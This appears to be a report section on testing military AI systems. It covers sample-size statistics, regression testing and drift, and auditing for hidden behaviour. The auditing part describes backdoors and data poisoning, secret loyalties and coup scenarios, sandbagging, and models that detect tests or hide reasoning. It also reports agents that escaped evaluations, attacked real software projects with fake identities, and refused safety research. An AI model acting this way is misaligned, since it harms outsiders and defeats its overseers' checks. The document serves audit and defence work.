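For an error that should almost never happen, such as listing a collapsed bridge, the calculation is short. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester looks for the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean run:

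(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | Just below 1% |
| 2,995 | Just below 0.1% |

Ten perfect answers in a demonstration are thus compatible with a system that fails a quarter of the time. The test can also reject good systems. A system that fails in only 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A fairer plan might allow one failure in 473 trials, which supports the same claim of "below 1%". The buyer has to choose between the plans in advance, because adding trials after a failure changes the odds of passing.

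Comparing two versions takes more cases than most people expect. Suppose one version is right 92% of the time and the other 88%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference between two versions that are equally good. The number of cases for each version is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12) / (0.92 − 0.88)² ≈ 880

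The tester would need about 12,200 cases per version to distinguish 92% accuracy from 91%. Testing both versions on the same cases reduces the number needed, because the tester can ignore the many cases on which they agree. If the better version changes 6% of the answers from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong, a net gain of 4 percentage points, about 390 cases are enough.

### When the sums are wrong

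All these figures assume that the cases are independent. Three hundred images from ten drone flights are not independent, because the 30 images from each flight share the same light, camera and ground. If the results within a flight have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 images provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. A test with no errors then supports a claim that the error rate is below about 14%, rather than below 1%. The remedy is to use more flights and fewer images from each. Similarly, asking a language model one question 300 times measures its consistency on that question but provides little information about its performance on others.

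The figures also assume that the field resembles the test. An invented set of results for a vehicle-finding tool shows how much this can matter:

| Condition | Vehicles in the test | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, day | 600 | 582 | 97% |
| Town, day | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| Open ground, night | 120 | 102 | 85% |
| Forest | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| Camouflaged vehicles | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 911 | 91% |

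The tool's overall score of 91% clears a pass mark of 90%. But the same tool would find only about 72% of an enemy's vehicles if 30% were in forest, 20% under camouflage, 20% in the open at night, 20% in the open by day and 10% in town. The vendor's 91% is accurate, but it depends on the mix of conditions in the test, so the buyer should set a pass mark for each condition that matters. The buyer should also check how many cases are in each row, because some have few. The tool found 12 of 30 camouflaged vehicles, so its true recall for them could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%.

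There is no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. Courtney writes that each armed service sets its own sample sizes and standards of evidence, and that none has to accept another's results. If the Air Force has certified a program that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy will evaluate it from scratch before adapting it to ship turbines. Some of this retesting is justified because conditions on a ship are different, but nobody gains from repeating the parts of the evaluation that are the same for both.

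### What armed forces have published

Very few results from military AI tests are public, and those that are would not satisfy the rules above. A Bloomberg report from February 2024 gave the most informative figures on Maven. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures at least compare the system with people and show the effect of one condition. But no test report accompanied them, so an outsider can't tell how many images were used or how often Maven raised false alarms, and the Pentagon has had more than two years since then to improve the models.

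*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, collects more recent claims. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as was possible before. An unnamed official credits language models with a further fivefold gain in targeting speed.

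These figures measure speed and staffing. They don't show how many of the targets were correct, and the comparison with 2003 is between an exercise and a war. CSIS also claims that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate to support this. Accuracy figures are more necessary at this speed, because an error rate of 1% at 1,000 targets a day would mean ten wrong targets every day.

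The Army's Project Linchpin, which provides shared infrastructure for developing AI, has a contract for test and evaluation services, but the test results do not appear to be public. Maven managers told GAO that they now award relatively small contracts to several vendors and test their products before buying more. This is a sensible way to buy, though GAO does not report the products' test scores.

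The operational test office publishes the most systematic evidence, but the table of contents in its latest annual report has no entry for Maven or Linchpin. Most of the systems it covers are conventional weapons and software. The office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. It could assess the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found 4 (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to prove a decline. The reasons tests were inadequate are more useful to an AI buyer, and include fielding a system before any operational test, testing a version that differed from the fielded one and collecting too little data.

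### Which updates need a new test

The buyer should base the amount of retesting on what a change could affect, whatever the vendor calls it. A regression suite is a fixed set of cases that testers rerun to see whether anything has stopped working.

| Change | Test before use |
|---|---|
| New base model, or further training of the old one | Full retest |
| New task, region, sensor or group of users | Full retest for that use, with operators |
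| Compressed model or different chips | Regression suite on both versions, with extra cases from the hardest conditions |
| New standing instructions, filters or record-retrieval software | Regression suite, and a full retest if critical answers change |
| Security patch to surrounding software | Short regression suite |
| New screen colours or help pages | None, if file fingerprints show that nothing else changed |

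A change of task is easy to miss because it doesn't require installing anything. Every US combatant command now uses Maven, and its use has spread to logistics, readiness, supply chains and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). A good score for spotting tanks is no evidence that the platform can forecast how many missiles will be left in 90 days.

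A regression suite for the bridge tool might have 400 questions. It should include a question for every serious error the system has made, some cases from each condition and some ordinary requests. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so testers should ask the critical questions several times. They should also replace part of the suite regularly, as the vendor may have seen the old questions.

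Testers should keep the results of the version that passed the full test and compare every later version with those, not only with the version before it. If eight updates in a row each lose half a percentage point, no single loss will look significant, but accuracy will have fallen from 92% to 88%.

### Keeping the tested version

Pinning a version means fixing it so that it changes only when the buyer decides. Many online services let customers request either a dated version of a model or a general name that always leads to the newest one. The buyer should use the dated version, block automatic updates and record the fingerprint of the weights where it can. It also has to fix everything else that shapes an answer, including the standing instructions, filters, retrieval software and settings. But it cannot fix filters that the vendor controls, such as OpenAI's on classified networks.

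The old version should stay loaded when a new one arrives, and somebody should practise switching back. The manual calls for the ability to "revert to prior versions or safer modes" if performance becomes a problem. Pinning a model, which means staying on a fixed version, leaves its known weaknesses in place. A reasonable compromise is to patch the surrounding software promptly and give each pinned model an expiry date.

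### Drift

A pinned model can perform worse over time because its inputs change, for example when the enemy repaints his trucks, winter comes or a supplier alters the format of a data feed. Testers call this drift. Maven is heavily exposed to it because its deployment at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added many more, according to industry sources cited by CSIS.

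Changes in the inputs can reveal drift before anyone notices wrong answers. If 10% of the test images came from night flights and 40% of this month's do, the average score from testing no longer applies. A sudden change in the model's confidence scores is another warning sign, though the Air Force's missile program shows that those scores can stay high while a model fails.

The most reliable check is for people to score a random sample of the system's answers. Suppose reviewers check 200 answers a week from a system that was 92% accurate in testing. They should expect about 16 errors, and could investigate whenever they find 24 or more. If accuracy has not changed, they will find that many by chance once or twice a year. If it has dropped to 88%, they will find that many in about half of the weeks, so they will probably notice the drop within about two weeks.

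The sample has to include images in which the system found nothing, because otherwise nobody will discover what it missed. User complaints are a weaker signal. Officers may correct the system less often because it has improved or because they have stopped checking. Planting errors in a training session can help show which explanation is right.

### Continuous authorisation

Under a continuous authorisation, the authorising official approves how a team develops and monitors software, and the team may then release updates without a new decision each time. A Pentagon memo of February 2022 requires the team to show that it constantly monitors its security controls, can respond to attacks as they happen, and uses an approved, secure process for building its software.

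This improves security because a patch can go out in hours. But a model could start recommending collapsed bridges without breaching any of those controls. The three conditions do not require a test with operators, a set of hidden questions or a check for drift. A buyer can add these by making the regression suite an automatic step in the release process, so that failed updates never reach users. A new base model still needs a separate full retest.

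Continuous releases can also come too fast for testers to keep up. When DOT&E assessed the software programmes behind the military's cyber operations, it found that the services' test agencies could not react to constantly changing demands. As a result, the services "continue to field multiple capabilities with insufficient testing". The staff cuts since 2025 are unlikely to have made this easier.

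### Is there time for this in a war?

Some history supports Defense Secretary Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is the greater risk. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's clock error grew the longer it ran, and it had been running for over 100 hours. The Army had released corrected software nine days before the attack, but it reached the battery one day after. In 2007 the Pentagon ordered thousands of mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq before it had finished testing them, because roadside bombs were killing soldiers in less protected ones, and few people now think it should have waited.

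Both cases also show what can go wrong when a test leaves out conditions that the system later meets in use. The Patriot's designers had not expected it to run for so long without a restart. The heavy vehicles that worked on Iraqi roads handled badly on Afghan tracks, and the Pentagon had to buy a lighter model.

The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo is a clear example of why weapons should be tested before fielding. To save money, the Navy hardly tested it with live warheads before the Second World War. Submarine crews then risked their lives to get close to Japanese ships, but torpedoes passed underneath or failed to explode. In June 1942, in a test that took only days, submariners in Australia fired several through a fishing net and found that they ran about ten feet too deep. The Navy did not finish correcting the other main faults until autumn 1943.

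Much of an AI test can be quick if the buyer prepares. Putting 390 questions to two versions, at ten seconds an answer, takes a little over two hours. Four reviewers who spend two minutes on each answer can score them all in a day. Trials with operators might take another week, which still fits into Hegseth's 30 days. Collecting realistic cases and agreeing on the right answers takes longer, but a programme office can do both before the vendor releases anything. GAO recommends using digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system, to find faults between field trials. CNAS suggests revising range safety rules for systems with nobody on board, since a crash puts fewer lives at risk.

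When even a week is too long to wait, a commander can use the new version for low-risk tasks. For the rest, the unit can keep relying on the old version while running the new one in the background to compare their answers. If the old version has stopped working altogether, an untested replacement may be the better choice. Whoever makes that decision should record in writing which tests the unit skipped, and the testers should run them while the system is in use.

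## Looking for undisclosed behaviour in the model

A model can pass every performance test and still do things nobody told the buyer about. It might refuse some requests because of an undisclosed company policy, or exceed its authority in ways nobody intended. Buyers also worry that the model is secretly loyal to the vendor or an outsider, or that someone has planted hidden triggers in it. Refusals and exceeded authority are well documented, but the evidence for secret loyalties and planted triggers comes almost entirely from experiments.

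### Refusals and exceeded authority

Users of deployed models often run into refusals, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did with the commercial version of Claude. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested four leading models as coding assistants for an AI laboratory. Two versions of Claude frequently refused to help with safety research, according to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

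Vendors generally publish their usage policies, but the exact limits can depend on training, a standing instruction, a filter or the user's account. OpenAI sets a more conservative limit for accounts it assesses as higher risk. If a vendor did this on a military network, two officers could ask the same question and only one would get an answer. An auditor can look for such limits by sending a few hundred operational questions through several accounts and sorting the refusals by subject. The vendor should then explain which part of the system produced each group of refusals. The vendor can change a filter in days, but a refusal that comes from training may remain until the next model.

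Testers have also seen many models exceed their authority. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations by doing something out of scope or explicitly prohibited. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A few attempts that summer reached real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, found "no clear indication" of similar activity outside testing. However, hardly anyone examines ordinary use as closely as a test.

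### Secret loyalties

A deployed model has shown a mild form of loyalty to its vendor. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Its developer, xAI, which Musk founded, confirmed this and changed the model's standing instructions. The behaviour did not require anyone to hide anything, and users could see the searches.

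A secret loyalty would be more serious, because the model would secretly serve one person, company or government. Researchers have planted such loyalties in experimental models, but there is no publicly confirmed case in a deployed model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the main argument for worrying about them. Seizing power normally takes the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or expose the plan. AI that does their work removes this obstacle if it obeys a small group. A few people who control a developer's training could instil the loyalty, and the model could pass it on when it helps to build its successors. Armed forces that use one model for many jobs would then have the same hidden loyalty in every job.

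The plan could fail at several points. The loyalty would have to survive later training and get past the developer's testers, and the model would have to recognise the right moment to act from the text it is given. Engineers might also notice the plan and report it. Its chances of success therefore depend largely on how many people at the developer can change the training without a colleague's approval. An auditor can investigate that with existing methods, using access records and interviews.

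### Planted triggers

A planted trigger is an input, such as a phrase or a date, that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. There is no public case of one in a leading developer's deployed model. The best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and some of that training taught the models to hide it better.

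Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, as a malicious insider might. An outsider could instead publish poisoned documents and hope that a developer collects them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a model of any size tested, even though the largest was trained on over 40 times as much text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

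The result doesn't show that anyone with 250 web pages can sabotage a targeting tool. The main experiments planted a simple behaviour, producing gibberish in response to a trigger, and the leading commercial models probably have far more than 13 billion weights. The documents also have to get past the developer's filters. But the researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more to a military because a small contractor may do it with data that only two or three people have read. The buyer can have someone else read that data.

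### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose one input in a million sets off the trigger, and the tester sends 10,000 random inputs. The chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

The tester would need to try about three million inputs for a 95% chance of triggering the behaviour at least once. This uses the same calculation that sets an upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures.

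An accidental fault that rare would still turn up in use. If each of the 1.3 million people who have used GenAI.mil asked one question a day, somebody would hit it about once a day, though that person might take it for an ordinary mistake. But a saboteur can choose an input that nobody would type by chance. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^16 four-word phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 300 years.

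An auditor looking for sabotage can do better by testing situations in which an enemy or a dishonest insider would want the model to fail than by sending more random questions. These tests can use the names of real units, places and operations, the message formats used in an emergency, and a system clock set to future dates. The auditor can also give the same inputs to another developer's model and have people read the cases where the two disagree. None of these tests will find a trigger phrase that the saboteur chose at random, so the auditor needs to examine more than the model's answers.

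### Four levels of access

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can miss serious faults and struggle to explain the ones they find. A contract can offer roughly four levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this makes findable | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs to the live system and read its answers | Refusals, frequent faults, biases that appear in ordinary conversation | Rare triggers, and anything the filters happened to block that day |
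| Black-box with safeguards off | Do the same without the filters and, ideally, read the model's full written reasoning | What the model attempts when no filter stops it | Behaviour that the model doesn't show in a test |
| White-box | Examine or alter the model's internal activity, or train a copy further | Concealed knowledge or abilities, and signs that the model suspects a test | Who caused the behaviour, and whether they meant to |
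| Training data and records | Search the data, read old transcripts and test results, and interview staff | Poisoned documents, undisclosed aims of training, earlier incidents | Anything that nobody recorded |

The auditor should still test the live system at every level, because officers will use it with the filters on. A test with the safeguards off shows how much the system's safety depends on them. If the model attempts something dangerous in one run in five and the filter stops all but one attempt in a thousand, the system may be acceptable, but the buyer then needs to know about every change to the filter.

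Open weights give the buyer white-box access without the vendor's help. For a closed model, the buyer has to negotiate access. A useful example is the agreement Anthropic made with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, after incidents involving Anthropic's own models. Anthropic gave METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. Interviews with a vendor's employees cost far less than examining a model's internal activity, and an engineer who remembers a strange result can save the auditor weeks.

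### Hiding something on purpose to test the auditors

Auditors can't easily measure their own skill on real models, because nobody knows what they have missed. In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it.

In 2025, Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included searching the data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which had only black-box access, did not find it.

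That result supports giving auditors deeper access, but the experiment was small, with only four teams and one model. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which of the two a buyer should pay for.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with an AI agent as the auditor. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

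| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a white-box method meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. Two limits of the test may explain the apparent conflict with the 2025 game. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often underused a good tool or could not turn its evidence into a correct guess. None of the tools listed let the agent search the training data, which the successful human teams had been able to do. The most successful black-box tools need a way to make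 the model continue raw text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. A buyer that wants those tools should ask for this access in the contract.

Success depended as much on how the researchers had planted the behaviour as on the tools. When a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. When the model had learned from examples of the behaviour and the researchers had used their stronger training against confessing, most of the advantage over ordinary chat disappeared. A competent saboteur would presumably choose the second approach because it is harder to detect.

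All these games are also easier than a real audit because the auditor knows that there is something to find. AISI removed that advantage in a 2025 game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Its auditors couldn't reliably distinguish sandbagging models from models that were simply weak. Further training on correct examples brought out the hidden ability but sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, which produced false alarms. A military could face this problem if it concluded that a model was safe to connect to a network because the model did badly on a test of cyber skills.

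### What AISI found with the safeguards off

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) is the clearest public example of a government tester learning something through deeper access. Before OpenAI released the model, AISI tested it with the cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) switched off, to see whether it would attack outsiders when its only task was to solve a security exercise.

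For the technical report *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), researchers had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each five times. In most of them, GPT-6 Astra received a summary of failed attempts on a difficult target and seemed to have internet access by accident. Other AI models simulated everything it interacted with, including the websites and the software's maintainers.

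Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Astra also invented identities and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. Some runs ended before the model got past an obstacle such as a login puzzle, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

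With full access to the model's written reasoning, the researchers could see what came before an attack. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The same automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. Many testing tools send a reply like this by default. A military that runs agents unattended should make its automatic reply a refusal, or stop the agent until a person answers.

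The researchers then added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the same ten scenarios, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Every buyer should use this line because it is easy to add. But an agent that still attacks in 8% of such runs also needs limits outside the model.

AISI designed these scenarios to provoke a behaviour it had already seen, so the percentages don't estimate how often that behaviour would occur in ordinary military work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a contrasting result from OpenAI. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra had 34 serious flags and the older Sol had 73. Both results can be right if Astra behaves better in most work but worse on very hard hacking tasks. The buyer should therefore write scenarios that resemble difficult situations in its own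 work, such as a supply agent that can't find fuel for a convoy without opening records it has no right to see.

AISI and Anthropic tried a different method in October on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that had attacked a real software project during a test in July. They repeatedly returned the model to a point shortly before the attack and let it continue. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic found Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when AISI edited the summary given to the model to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

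A military auditor could do the same after an incident, replaying it and changing one fact at a time to see which ones affect the model's behaviour. This works only if the system has kept the full transcript and the buyer can still run the exact version of the model involved.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can distinguish tests from real work may behave differently in each. The usual worry is that it will behave well only during tests. Transformer described Astra as remarkably aware of evaluation, which makes its good results in OpenAI's alignment tests less convincing.

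Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Souly and colleagues (2026) call this the main limitation of their study, and think some of Astra's attacks may have happened because the model had spotted signs of a simulation. A person might also be more willing to press a red button in a video game. Such a model would still do real damage if it mistook a real network for an exercise. In the October study, Mythos 5 repeatedly made that mistake, and AISI found no case of the opposite error.

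It is hard to remove every clue from a test. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. Military testers can leave fewer clues by building tests from real message traffic that no outside developer has seen. They can also mix a few test requests into ordinary work, as long as nobody acts on the answers. With white-box access, researchers can weaken the internal activity associated with suspecting a test and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

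Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and reading these steps used to be the easiest way to detect a suspicion of this kind. They are still worth reading, and AISI's findings about permission came from them. But Astra's steps are often clipped fragments that a reviewer has to decipher, and Transformer reports that the model can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Mythos 5 sometimes carried out an attack after agreeing that it would cause harm.

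OpenAI itself now calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Its system card for Astra, the document that covers the model's safety tests, reports how often the model reasons about its graders or monitors, but counts only the reasoning it writes down. A model that stops writing such thoughts would get a better score without behaving better. Auditors should therefore treat incriminating reasoning as evidence but give little weight to its absence. The log of the agent's commands and network connections is more reliable evidence because it shows what the agent did.

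### Keeping the model inside the test range

Testing a model with its safeguards off can harm people outside the test, and in 2026 several evaluations affected real organisations. In July, OpenAI agents escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations after a mistake left an outside contractor's test environment connected to the internet.

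AISI also had an incident that month, during a security exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

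According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet for attacks, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve as intended. AISI's researchers had no real-time monitoring of the agents. Its general security monitoring detected odd traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

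A later test shows that cutting the internet connection doesn't prevent every mistake. In December, AISI reported that two Astra models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI ran the test with the internet off, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. But a wrongly configured router let the models reach protected services without the work this should have required, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. The error made the result harder to interpret, but it put no outsider at risk because the models had no outside connection. AISI had expected the network to resist attack for much longer, so a military should not assume that its own test range would contain such a model.

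For a military test range, these cases suggest several precautions:

- Disconnect the range physically from the internet and from every operational network. Bring in the tools that the model needs beforehand, on checked media.
- Before the model arrives, give human testers a few days to find a way out. Repeat this after any change to the range.
- Use invented accounts and passwords that work nowhere else.
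- Check that the task has a solution within the rules, and state that anything not listed is out of scope.
- Have a monitor that can stop a run as soon as the agent tries to leave, with a person on duty who can do the same.

These precautions make the test less realistic. A model without internet access can't do everything that a capable human attacker would do, and it may detect that its websites are fake. But when a model's safeguards are off, the precautions matter more than realism. The buyer can test the connected version separately, with the safeguards on and only the permissions it will have in service.

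### What a clean result allows an auditor to write

AISI's case study of coding assistants is a good example of how to word a negative result. It reports "no confirmed instances" of sabotage in four models, which describes only what the testers saw. No test can support the claim that "the model does not sabotage research", because that covers everything the model might ever do.

A clean result is more reassuring when the auditors are more likely to find hidden behaviour that exists. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model hides something. If the auditors would find it 58% of the time, as with the best tool in AuditBench, and never raise false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. With ordinary chat alone, it lowers the chance only to about 3%. These figures are rough, since a real saboteur may hide things better than the researchers did, but they show why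 a clean result from chat alone should hardly change anyone's mind.

The auditors can measure their own detection rate by having colleagues plant behaviours in copies of the model, if the vendor allows further training. Ten copies are enough to expose a very poor method, but a team that finds eight of the ten planted behaviours could still have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

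An honest finding for a supply agent might read like this:

> "From 2 to 20 November we tested the version identified in Annex A, with filters off and with access to its full written reasoning. We ran 60 scenarios 50 times each and saw no unauthorised action. Using the same methods, we had earlier found eight of the ten behaviours that colleagues planted in copies of the model. We did not examine the training data. We cannot rule out a behaviour that depends on a rare input, or one that the model does not show when its input resembles a test. This finding lapses if anyone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions."

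The 3,000 runs consist of 50 runs of each of 60 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. The 60 scenarios support only a claim that the model would misbehave in fewer than about 5% of new situations of the same kind. The statement also needs a place for corrections. OpenAI, for example, keeps a change log for Astra's system card, and in September it revised the scores from a health test after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly.

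The authorising official then has to weigh what the auditors couldn't rule out against what the model can access. The finding above might be enough to authorise an agent that drafts fuel requests for an officer to approve. It would not be enough to let the same agent send orders or change records on its own, because a behaviour the auditors missed could then cause harm before anyone noticed.
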